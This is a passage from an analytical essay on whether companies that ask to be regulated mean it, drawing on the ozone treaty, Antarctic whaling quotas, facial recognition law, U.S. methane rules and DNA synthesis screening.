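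Philip Morris's support makes sense if it expected the law to cost its rivals more. The political scientist Amanda Kennard argued similarly in 2020 that a firm may support climate regulation that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs more. This helps predict which firms will ask for a rule, but not whether the rule will work, because a company with clean power plants would have the same motive either way.

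Firms often ask to be regulated. The Washington Examiner's *Please stop being surprised when businesses say ‘Regulate me’* lists several examples, including Goldman Sachs supporting higher capital requirements in 2010, and H&R Block and the maker of TurboTax supporting regulation of their own industry. The article argues that some companies want to reassure customers and others want to price out smaller competitors, but a company could easily want both.

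### Telling capture from a shared interest

The details of a rule are usually a better guide to whom it protects than the motives of the firms that asked for it. Exemptions are a good place to start, especially those for companies already in business. A grandfather clause can be fair to people who invested under the old rules, but the firms that asked for a standard may then never have to meet it. Exempting small firms is unlikely to protect the market leader, but it can leave much of the harm in place, as the Victorian commissioners feared in the case of small workshops.

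Limits on entry are sometimes part of what makes a rule work. With the total whiting catch fixed, another boat could only have restarted the race, whereas another trucking company would have given customers more choice and probably lower prices. A limit on entry helps the rule work if a newcomer that obeyed the rule would still add to the harm it is meant to prevent. Otherwise, the limit mainly benefits the firms already there.

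Who writes the standard also matters. American manufacturers drafted their own NRA codes, whereas Parliament overruled the potters on the half-time system. Regulators often need companies' technical knowledge, so some involvement is unavoidable, but it is more reassuring when the regulator overrules the firms on some points.

Fixed costs are the hardest of these signs to interpret, since a proper safety test may cost the same however small the company is. Small firms could close because of that cost without anyone having wanted them to. But the government can often pay for part of the test or charge larger companies more, without making the test easier to pass. A large firm that supports the test but opposes that kind of help probably wants more from the rule than safety.

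## What happens when some competitors are beyond the law's reach?

Congress could regulate every American railroad and trucking company, but it can't stop a foreign firm from doing what Congress has banned at home. Fear of outsiders, the competitors a rule does not reach, is a common objection to national limits, including limits on AI that would not apply in China. Antarctic whalers and the makers of chemicals that damage the ozone layer both had this problem. The chemical companies came under a treaty that every country has now joined. The whalers tried private agreements and then treaties, but by the early 1960s they had killed so many whales that they could no longer fill their quota.

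### Why DuPont changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but in the meantime it fought restrictions.

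*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how this first controversy hurt the company. American consumer-goods firms began dropping CFC aerosols in 1975, and federal agencies then acted against most of those that remained. European governments rejected this approach, so European producers kept selling. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and their spare capacity held CFC prices down for more than a decade.

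In the early 1980s new studies predicted less ozone loss, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Then in 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont called for a United Nations agreement to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but concluded that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

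DuPont said it was following the science. That explanation fits the 1988 decision better than the one in 1986, when scientists were still arguing about whether the ozone hole had a natural cause. But two of DuPont's own scientists had begun reviewing the evidence in June 1986, and they found that growing CFC production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tested. So science probably played some part in both decisions.

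DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, so their existence doesn't explain the timing. They would sell for 5–10 times the price of the main CFCs, and few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. A worldwide limit could make them very profitable. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with one family of substitutes, HCFCs. If 40 tonnes at five times the price replaced 100 tonnes of CFCs, revenue would double, although the substitutes also cost more to make. CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity, but few companies had the research budgets to compete in substitutes.

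DuPont also feared that the United States would again regulate alone. Its environmental manager and the director of the industry's lobby group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont would have liked 20–30 years to switch, but it preferred a compromise treaty to a faster American phase-out. Its support for the treaty also depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would not gain an advantage.

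Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, science and economic interest were all necessary. One case can't prove this, but the fear of acting alone best explains why DuPont wanted an international rule, and the market for substitutes explains why it could accept a phase-out. The company did not get everything it hoped for. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs over the company's objections.

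### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to ACHR News' *The 1990s*. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market for CFCs at $2.7 billion a year. The treaty aimed to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to end it completely by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995. Poorer countries had more time, but all CFC production was supposed to stop by 2010.

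The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1 January 1990, according to UNEP's text of *Article 4*. Exports were harder to control, and the treaty dealt with them through its definition of consumption, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), printed in full:

consumption = production + imports − exports

From 1993, a country could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption. If it made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member, all 100 tonnes counted against its allowance, instead of 80.

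Poorer countries needed a better reason to join than the threat of losing trade. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of CFCs, so poorer ones objected to paying for damage they had not caused. But their own use was growing fast enough to threaten the treaty if they stayed out. In 1990 richer members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries switch. The fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund had paid out $3.9 billion by 2025, and that the countries it supports had phased out more than 756,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances by 2021.

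The bill has grown as the treaty has covered more chemicals. The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for 1991–93 and $965 million for 2024–26. In November 2026 members approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The treaty's expert panel had estimated that poorer countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–29, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the negotiations. Some of that money is needed to cut HFCs, which members agreed in 2016 to do. HFCs are substitutes for CFCs that do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate.

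Regular reviews let the treaty start with a modest cut and deepen it later. Scientists assess the ozone layer every four years, and the next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The reviews also gave companies some influence, because governments relied on the companies to say which substitutes were ready.

The producers largely kept their word once they had a treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that even France's Atochem, which had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, came to support it. Thirteen producers shared the work of testing substitutes for toxicity and environmental harm while competing to sell them. DuPont spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. In 1988 nobody expected commercial production of HFC-134a, a new refrigerant, before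 1993. A year later DuPont planned to start by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of its British rival ICI.

This was displacement, but it helped the treaty because companies were now competing to replace CFCs. But in the rush for substitutes, companies and officials largely ignored warnings that HCFCs and HFCs might need limits of their own.

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world, if current policies continue.

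### The factories that kept making CFC-11

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, had unexpectedly risen. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, so some emissions were normal. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* compares the amount in the air with the amount these leaks should produce. Leaks could account for the emissions in the first years after 2010, but not for the increase after 2012, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11. Total emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2016, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*.

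Scientists can narrow down where a gas comes from by checking which winds bring it to a monitoring station. They traced the new CFC-11 mainly to factories in northeastern China. Axios' *UN report* (2023) says these emissions have fallen significantly since 2018, putting the ozone layer back on course to recover.

China was already a member of the treaty, so a ban on trade with outsiders could not have stopped these factories. Official production figures would not have exposed them either, because the factories did not report their output. Air measurements took several years to reveal the problem, but the fall in emissions that followed suggests that China could stop much of the production once other countries knew about it.

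Air measurements have also exposed a weakness in the treaty itself. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years.

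### How Antarctic whalers got away from the rules

In the early twentieth century, whaling companies needed harbours to process their catch into oil for soap and margarine. The best harbours in the Antarctic were on British islands such as South Georgia, so Britain could license the companies and limit their boats. Britain lost this control in the late 1920s, when new factory ships with a ramp at the stern let crews haul whales on board and process them on the high seas, where no single country makes the law.

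Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, counts 17 factory ships in the Antarctic in 1927/28 and 41 in 1930/31, when whalers killed more than 40,000 whales. In the spring of 1931 the price of whale oil fell from £25 to £10 a ton within months, according to *Le Nord* (1938), and the Norwegian fleet stayed at home the following season.

The companies then agreed to produce less. *Limit Imposed* reported that each got a quota 38% below the average of its 1930/31 production and its capacity. Companies could sell their quotas, so the owner of an old ship could retire it and sell its quota. They also set a catch limit in blue whale units, which were based on how much oil each species gave. One blue whale equalled two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, according to Statistics Norway. In 1932/33 the companies caught 16,985 units, below their limit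 of 18,584.

Two companies had stayed out of the agreement from the start, as the British Legation in Oslo reported in *Restriction of whaling operations in the Antarctic during the season 1932/33* (1932). One belonged to Unilever, the biggest buyer of whale oil. Unilever broke with the next year's agreement, and one of the Norwegian companies later made its own deal to sell oil to Unilever.

New countries were also entering the industry. Germany wanted its own supply of fat and had nine expeditions by 1937. Japan started with an old Norwegian factory ship and had five expeditions by 1939. Norway tried to keep its expert gunners off foreign ships, but the best of them ignored the law if the pay was good enough. For the 1936/37 season, Britain and Norway limited Antarctic whaling from factory ships to three months, but only for their own nationals, according to *Antarctic Whaling* (1938).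 The following season, whalers of all nations killed 46,000 whales, more than in 1930/31.

In 1938 governments considered refusing to sell whaling ships and equipment to countries outside their agreement, or to buy those countries' whale oil. They dropped both ideas at a conference where they were making concessions to attract Japan, which promised to comply later but did not. A ban on its oil could have hurt Japan badly, because its main customer, Germany, was inside the agreement, but Germany might never have accepted one.

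### The race for blue whale units

After the war, fifteen countries signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The commission began with an Antarctic limit of 16,000 blue whale units a season, a number three scientists had come up with in 1944 without knowing how many whales there were. The Norwegian delegate who proposed the limit later admitted it was "just a bit too much".

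The whole fleet shared this limit. Ships reported their catches every week to an office in Norway, which closed the season when the total neared the limit, so each crew raced to catch whales before the others did. The number of catcher boats rose from 216 in 1949/50 to 270 in 1951/52, although the limit stayed the same. National quotas would have slowed the race, but the convention did not let the IWC set them.

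Counting in blue whale units also left the rarest species unprotected. A crew that made its living from fin whales would still shoot any blue whale it met, because one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales and was quicker to catch.

A government could also exempt itself from an IWC decision by objecting within 90 days. In 1958 the IWC kept the limit at 14,500 units, and all five countries whaling in the Antarctic from factory ships objected, which raised it to 15,000. They had meanwhile begun trying to divide the catch outside the IWC. They agreed on 20% for the Soviet Union but could not agree on how to split the other 80%, and Norway and the Netherlands left the IWC in 1959. By the time all five signed an agreement in 1962, there was less to divide, and in 1962/63 their ships caught only 11,306 of the 15,000 units allowed.

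In 1963 a committee of three independent scientists reported that whalers could sustainably kill about 5,000 fin whales a year, or 2,500 units. It also recommended complete protection for blue whales and humpbacks. The IWC set the limit at 10,000 units, and the fleets caught 8,429. Holt was one of the three scientists, so he is not a neutral source, but a limit the whole fleet could not reach was plainly too high to protect the whales.

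Short-sightedness was only part of the reason. As Holt explains, the mathematician Colin Clark showed in the 1970s that wiping out a slow-breeding species can be profitable. Suppose a whale population is worth $100 million and grows by 4% a year. Catching only the growth brings in $4 million a year forever. Killing all the whales and investing the money at 8% brings in $8 million a year. Companies in this position could still want a catch limit to avoid wasting money on extra boats, but they would have little reason to want one low enough to save the whales.

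### The catches the Soviet Union hid

The Soviet Union had declined to join other countries in objecting to lower limits in the mid-1950s, and called the reduction "a correct and progressive step". Its fleets were meanwhile ignoring the limits. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, drew on formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet ships killed 534,119 whales worldwide and left 178,726 of them out of their reports. Their figures for the Antarctic show which species they hid:

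| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,778 | 338,336 |

The Soviet fleets may have over-reported fin whales to account for products from other species. Their humpback catches caused a population crash that closed whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand, whose owners had no idea how many whales the Soviets were taking.

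The system of inspection made this easy. Under the 1937 agreement, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints, each government appointed and paid the inspectors on its own ships and prosecuted its own whalers. The post-war convention kept national inspectors. The Soviet state, which was supposed to catch violations, also set its fleet's production targets. Norway proposed international observers in 1955, but they did not start work until 1972. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, found that illegal catches continued even then. According to *What's the catch?*, one observer could not watch the deck day and night, and some observers colluded with the whalers.

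Japan also falsified its reports. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) compared the lengths it reported for female sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere with true records from a Soviet fleet. Only 2.8% of the females the Soviet fleet killed were long enough to be legal, while Japan claimed that 98.5% of the females it killed were. Both countries hunted the same species in the same period, so honest measurements could hardly have differed that much.

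False reports also led the IWC to make worse rules. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. The IWC thought whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum length to encourage them to take more females, which the fleets had already severely depleted.

### Comparing the two treaties

The number of competitors doesn't explain why the ozone treaty did so much better than the whaling quotas. A few large companies dominated CFC production, but Antarctic whaling had few competitors too. Only five countries were whaling there from factory ships in the late 1950s. By 1965 only three were left, and the quota was still above what the scientists advised.

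Whether a company could sell the substitute itself probably made the biggest difference to what it wanted. DuPont could sell its customers a more expensive chemical. A whaling company's customers could switch to vegetable oil, but they would usually buy it from another company, so a smaller quota left the whaling company with idle ships and debts.

The ozone fund paid poorer countries to stop using CFCs, whereas the IWC charged countries without whaling fleets nearly as much as those that profited from whaling. Its fees kept out many poor countries that might have voted for lower limits. Whaling companies got some compensation for leaving the industry by selling their ships. Japan bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets in the 1960s, but it also bought their quotas, so the sales didn't spare any whales.

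The effect of the trade penalties is harder to judge, because the ozone treaty combined them with payments and the whaling countries never tried them. In whaling, they would have been most useful before the war, when Japan still needed foreign ships and a foreign market. They could not have stopped the Soviet Union from cheating, since it belonged to the IWC, just as China belonged to the ozone treaty.

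Catching members who cheat depends on measurement. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, so scientists can detect it without access to the factories, and they reported the new emissions about six years after the rise began. Soviet whalers hid their catches for about thirty years because nobody outside the fleet could count whales already processed at sea. The IWC needed observers on board, but it could send them only after the whaling countries agreed to take them.

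## Do firms stand by the request when a bill arrives or the government turns?

DuPont asked for an ozone treaty in 1986, and governments signed one the next year. Companies that ask for regulation often wait much longer, get a bill whose terms they dislike, or see a new government start to repeal what they asked for. Microsoft wanted a law on facial recognition and lobbied for the one its home state passed in 2020. Several large oil companies asked the United States to keep regulating methane, but when the government reopened the rules in 2025, their main trade association asked for weaker ones.

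### Microsoft gets its law

Facial recognition software identifies people by comparing faces in photographs or video with stored pictures. In December 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked governments to start passing laws on it in 2019. In *Govt. regulation & company safeguards needed to prevent discrimination & surveillance*, Smith (2018) warned of a "commercial race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between behaving responsibly and winning business. For instance, a company that refuses to sell to a police force it distrusts may lose the contract to a rival.

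In March 2020, Washington State passed a facial recognition law that Microsoft had lobbied for, according to The Next Web's *Washington state passes Microsoft-approved facial recognition laws* (2020). Senator Joe Nguyen, who sponsored the bill, also worked for Microsoft. Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* summarizes the rules for state and local agencies. They must announce what they want the software for, and they can use it only if the supplier lets outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. A person has to check any result that could deny someone a service. Police generally need a warrant to track people or identify them in real time, except in emergencies or to find a missing person.

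The American Civil Liberties Union and the state's sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed the bill, for more or less opposite reasons (Biometric Update, *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law*). The bill gave people no right to sue. A broader privacy bill failed in the same session, largely because legislators could not agree on whether to include that right, according to Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020). The governor vetoed a task force that would have studied abuses of the technology, because the budget had no money for it (Inside Privacy, *Washington Enacts New Facial Recognition Law*).

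Microsoft stood by its request, but the law required little of the company. Most of the duties fall on agencies, and the main one for suppliers, giving testers access, is probably easy for a company that already sells software over the internet. A year earlier, the state's legislators had been unable to agree on whether to ban the technology. Microsoft wanted rules that let agencies keep using it, and the law settled the question in its favour.

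The law's design was a sensible way to slow the race, because every supplier that wanted a Washington agency's business had to meet the same terms. But it did not cover private customers or the other 49 states.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies restricted their facial recognition businesses without a law requiring it. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year to give Congress time to act. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Congress did not pass one, and Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, while Microsoft kept its ban and later applied it to a newer AI service. IBM's promise was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 the company took on a biometrics contract for the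 British Home Office that included face matching, which IBM maintained was not the general-purpose technology it had given up.

These pauses are better evidence of sincerity than the lobbying was, because the companies gave up sales, though police contracts were probably a small part of each company's business. The pauses did little to stop police from using the technology, because specialists such as Clearview AI had made no such promise and kept selling it. Facial recognition only partly fits the two-firm example of a race. Suppliers lose business by holding back alone, but it isn't clear that they would all earn more if they all held back. Most of the harm falls on the people the software watches or misidentifies, rather than on the suppliers.

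### Why oil companies wanted a methane rule

Methane is the main component of natural gas, and over a century it warms the climate about 30 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Wells and pipelines leak it, and operators sometimes release it to relieve pressure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on methane from new wells in 2016. Shell was the first oil major to signal support for them, according to its letter in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Diverse Support for S.J. Res. 14 and Federal Methane Regulations* (2021). From 2017, Shell urged the Trump administration to keep the limits but refine them. ExxonMobil wrote to the EPA about the rules in 2019 and published its own model regulations in 2020.

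The administration ended direct federal regulation anyway in 2020. The next year Congress passed a resolution to restore it. The committee's list of supporters included Shell, BP, ExxonMobil, Total, Equinor, Occidental, Devon and Pioneer.

Shell's American president, Gretchen Watkins, gave several reasons in a newspaper article. France had blocked a $7 billion deal for American gas weeks after the repeal, which she took as a warning from customers. Companies can also sell the methane they capture. And the industry could not present gas as good for the climate while it leaked.

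The second reason weakens the case for a law. If a leak wastes $3 of gas and costs $2 to fix, a company will fix it without being required to. Rules matter for the leak that costs $5 to fix. A company that repairs it loses $2, while every American producer shares the cleaner reputation, including those that fixed nothing. This free-riding resembles a race, but one producer's leak does not take customers from its neighbour the way an extra fishing boat takes fish, so methane is a looser parallel.

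The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest trade association, opposed federal methane rules for years, then changed its position two days after President Biden took office in January 2021. The National Security Archive (2026) quotes an email in which API's president, Mike Sommers, told members that API "needs to be at the table". In *American Petroleum Institute Methane Reversal Lacks Credibility*, EDF complained that API had spent the Obama and Trump years attacking sensible rules.

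Companies that spoke well of regulation were not always consistent either. In 2017 a senior BP executive wrote about the first meeting of API's voluntary programme to reduce methane emissions. He hoped the programme would "stave off future regulation", or at least help the industry shape the rules when they came. BP may have changed its mind by 2021. Shell's support for regulation is easier to believe, because it argued for keeping the rule while the government was trying to get rid of it.

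### What the industry asked for in 2025

The Biden administration went well beyond the 2016 limits. In March 2024 EPA finalised tighter standards for new wells and told states to draw up plans for existing ones. It also created a "super emitter" programme, under which certified outsiders look for very large leaks, often by satellite. Separately, companies had to estimate their emissions more fully for the federal greenhouse gas reporting programme, and a new fee applied to emissions above a threshold.

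In March 2025 the new Trump administration said it would reconsider nearly all of this. The heads of ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies had already asked Trump not to scrap the methane rules, according to ExxonKnews' *With methane rules on the chopping block, where does Big Oil stand?* (2025). The table shows the requests made by API and two associations of independent producers, the American Exploration & Production Council (AXPC) and the Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA).

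| Rule | What the associations wanted | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Methane fee | API, AXPC and IPAA: repeal | Delayed it until 2034 |
| 2024 limits on leaks, venting and flaring | API: later deadlines; AXPC: no super emitter programme | Postponed many deadlines by 18 months; proposed ending the programme |
| Greenhouse gas reporting | API and AXPC: keep it | Proposed ending it for most facilities |
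| Methane section of that reporting | All three: looser or simpler calculations | Proposed looser reporting and a delay until 2034 |

So the industry defended the reporting system while trying to change what it would report. One consultant had predicted that the new method would raise some companies' reported emissions four to ten times, although another expected an increase of about 16%. A lawyer for the gas utilities' association gave Trump's transition team part of the reason for keeping the system, which was that the association's members rely on federal data to show investors and customers that their emissions have fallen. Sommers gave another reason, that companies prefer even strict regulation to a decade of uncertainty. Both explanations could be true. Some producers, including fracking billionaire Harold Hamm's Continental Resources, wanted no federal reporting at all.

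InfluenceMap's *Methane Bulletin* found that many companies and associations wanted the methane standards weakened but not revoked, partly to keep access to the European market, which is introducing its own standards for imported gas.

Fieldnotes' *And Not Much More* counts at least 38 discussions of methane rules between EPA and oil and gas interests in the administration's first year. ProPublica reported that the official in charge, a former oil lobbyist, had asked industry groups for specific regulatory wording. AXPC's view of the super emitter programme changed when the government did. In May 2024 the association told EPA that the programme served "an important function" and could be improved. A year later it called the programme a significant strain on resources and recommended dropping it.

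In April 2026 EPA loosened the requirements for flares and vented gas more than it had first proposed, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Finalizes Weakened Standards for OOOO Rules* (2026). A much larger proposal, on 27 October, would end the super emitter programme and let more oil wells burn off their gas, as long as the flare destroys 95% of the pollution. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), EPA puts the savings at $45 billion and says "all oil and natural gas producers" complained that the 2024 rule was unworkable. That claim about all producers appears to conflict with ExxonMobil's account of its own position.

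### How far ExxonMobil kept to its request

ExxonMobil did more than most to separate itself from the opposition. It left IPAA in 2022, partly because the association had lobbied against strong methane rules, as E&E News' *Exxon leaves oil lobbying group over climate differences* reported. At the end of 2024 it also left AXPC. In its *Assessment methodology and results*, ExxonMobil complains that AXPC had pushed back aggressively on the Biden administration's methane rules. Of the 65 groups the company assessed, it rated only AXPC as misaligned with its climate policy.

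It rated API as aligned. In Argus Media's *Exxon blames oil group exit on climate principles* (2025), three oil company leaders said that AXPC and API had held virtually identical positions for years and often signed the same letters. They spoke anonymously and may have resented the criticism, but API's requests in 2025 support their main point. A company gives up fairly little when it shows disagreement by leaving a smaller association but stays in the one that defended later deadlines.

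In a letter, ExxonMobil itself asked EPA to withdraw its plan to end the greenhouse gas reporting programme, or at least to gather more evidence first, according to Inside EPA's *Exxon Urges EPA To Seek Additional Input Before Killing GHG Reporting* (2025). ExxonMobil's *2026 Advancing Climate Solutions Report* (2026) includes the letter among examples of the company's advice to regulators. None of the examples after February 2023 concerns the methane limits themselves, though the list may be incomplete. The company also reports cutting methane emissions per unit of production by more than 60% between 2016 and 2025. These figures are partly estimates, but they suggest that it was doing some of what it wanted the law to require.

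ExxonMobil's position in Europe is harder to reconcile with its position at home. In April 2026 ExxonMobil and BP joined a coalition that asked EU governments to "stop the clock" on their methane rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy, Chemical Sectors Urge EU to Ease Imminent Emission Rules* (2026). A German lobbying register entry from June, ExxonMobil Central Europe Holding's *Änderung Fristen in der EU-Methanverordnung* (2026), seeks a temporary suspension, followed by deadlines based on how many certifiers and auditors are available. A shortage of auditors is a fair reason for delay, but a weaker European rule would also leave American producers with less need for a credible rule at home, because European customers were one of their main reasons for wanting one.

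ExxonMobil probably also had a commercial reason to want American regulation. An analyst at Wood Mackenzie told Argus that large firms can more easily afford the equipment and staff to control methane. A researcher at Columbia University added that strict rules could help ExxonMobil buy competitors that couldn't comply. This is a clear case of raising rivals' costs, but the regulation may still be good policy. Wells that produce very little account for around 6% of American oil and gas but roughly half of the industry's methane emissions, so a rule that burdens their owners most would target much of the pollution.

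EPA's October proposal may give those wells easier standards. EPA counts about 783,000 of them, or 79% of all American wells. Companies have until 16 December 2026 to comment, and a large producer that meant what it said in 2021 has both a public and a selfish reason to object.

API's record amounts to defection, because the oil associations opposed the parts that make a methane limit binding. They objected to the outside monitors and the fee, and sought more room to estimate their own emissions. The potters' allies also argued over terms, but they did not oppose the inspectors.

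### A tax that nobody expected to pay

For years ExxonMobil had also promoted a carbon tax, which would make companies pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2021 reporters from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, posed as headhunters and secretly recorded Keith McCoy, a senior Washington lobbyist for the company. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, but that supporting one "gives us a talking point". Channel 4 broadcast the recording on 30 June.

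The company's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologised and said that the comments "in no way represent the company's position". He restated its "firm commitment" to carbon pricing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. McCoy wrote that he was "deeply embarrassed" and apologised to his colleagues, as Offshore Engineer's *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* reported. The following month, House Oversight Democrats (2021) wrote to McCoy and, based on his remarks, described the company's support as a publicity stunt.

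McCoy thought he was talking to a recruiter, so he had no need to repeat the company's public position, but he also had some reason to sound worldly. The recording shows that a senior lobbyist expected ExxonMobil never to have to choose between backing and fighting a carbon tax, which makes the company's promise of support worth little. It does not prove that ExxonMobil would have fought the tax.

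ExxonMobil's investment planning is only loosely relevant to this question. The company includes a price on emissions when it evaluates projects in countries that charge one. For 2025 and 2026 it applied no price in other countries, though it assumes that some of them will have one from 2027. Although this looks bad for a company that calls carbon pricing important, a sincere supporter of the tax might do the same, because a company that was alone in pricing carbon would lose projects to its competitors.

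The carbon tax is the loosest parallel. It would not obviously benefit oil producers as a group, since it would make their main product more expensive. But natural gas producers might take business from coal, which emits far more carbon dioxide for the same electricity.

### The companies that make DNA

DNA synthesis companies are much closer to a true race. They make DNA to order for laboratories, and a few of the sequences a customer could order would help someone make a dangerous virus. Many large suppliers compare orders with lists of such sequences and check who the customer is. Several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to set a common standard for this screening. Members screen voluntarily, and some companies have asked for a law requiring all suppliers to screen.

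Suppose screening adds $10 to the cost of a $200 order. A supplier that skips it can charge 5% less and deliver sooner, because nobody has to investigate suspicious matches. If cheaper technology brings the price down to $50 while a check still costs $10, the discount grows to 20%. Honest customers have little reason to pay extra, since the screening protects everyone else. Each supplier therefore gains by checking less. But all of them would be safer if everyone checked, because an outbreak that began with one careless supplier could bring harsh regulation on the whole industry.

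A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced in 2023 would have required binding federal rules on screening DNA orders, but Congress did not pass it. In 2024 the White House instead issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Attaching conditions to public money is useful, but it does not reach private buyers or foreign suppliers that have other customers. Customers could also avoid screening by printing DNA on desktop machines in their own laboratories, unless the rule covers the machines too.

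A company that already screens would gain from a mandate because its rivals would have to pay for screening too. That gives it a selfish motive, but here the rivals' costs are lower because they skip a precaution the public needs.

### How to test a request

Support for a specific bill is better evidence of commitment than support for "regulation", because a company can favour regulation in general and still oppose every bill. The evidence is stronger still if the company did not write the bill and keeps backing it after losing an argument over the terms. Microsoft's support for the Washington law meets only the first, easier standard. The oil companies did somewhat better in 2021, because they backed the return of a rule whose contents they already knew.

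Trade associations often do the lobbying that a company would not want to do under its own name. But any member can be outvoted, so an association's lobbying may not reflect a particular company's position. Publicly contradicting the association is stronger evidence of that position, as when Shell urged its own associations and reluctant competitors to support the 2021 resolution. ExxonMobil's departures are also evidence, though weaker than a letter to EPA opposing API's position on the methane limits would have been.

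When a company accepts a rule that costs it more than its rivals, that is strong evidence of sincere support, because it is hard to explain as a commercial tactic. Philip Morris accepted one such term in the 2009 tobacco law, which based fees on market share. Supporting a rule that costs a company less than its rivals is much weaker evidence of insincerity, because firms that have already cleaned up usually find a strict rule cheapest to obey and are also the most likely to believe in it.

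How a company behaves before a law exists is the easiest test to misread. As in the two-firm example, a company that keeps racing may still sincerely want a limit. A company can also restrain itself to head off a law, as the BP executive hoped. The pauses in sales to police are more persuasive because Microsoft promised to maintain its own until Congress passed a national law. It is fair to expect a company that would fall behind if it stopped alone to take the cheap precautions and not lobby against the expensive ones.

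The methane rules suggest that we should also look at what a company says about inspection and penalties. API could endorse federal regulation and oppose the fee in good faith, but a producer that expects to obey a limit and worries that others won't should want inspections. In Texas, the large oil companies needed the shipping certificates because their neighbours were cheating. An industry that asks for a rule but objects to inspection probably wants the reputation it gains by asking more than it wants the limit.

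## What separated the limits that held from those that failed?

Whether a limit lasts seems to depend more on its design than on companies' sincerity. Some of the East Texas operators who signed a request for quotas were probably also selling hot oil, and Red Bull broke the cost cap after saying it believed in controlling costs, but both limits survived.

| Case | Limit on | Who measured it | Penalty | Competitors outside it | What firms did instead | How long it lasted | Did the public gain? |
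|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potteries | Working hours, dirty workshops | Factory inspectors | Fines | Foreign potteries | Improved stoves and clay preparation | From 1864; Parliament covered more trades in 1867 | Yes, at least from cleaner air |
| Formula One | Team spending | The FIA | Fine, less testing | None | Unclear | Since 2021 | Little effect |
| Pollock and whiting | Each company's share of the catch | Observers, a private tracking firm | Payment for exceeding a share | None in pollock; newcomers in whiting | Moved some boats to other fisheries | Pollock: since 1999 | Probably, through less waste |
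| Texas oil | Barrels per well | State inspectors, then a federal shipping board | Fines, prison, loss of the oil | Foreign producers | Drilled extra wells | 1935–72 with federal help | Mixed: less waste, higher prices |
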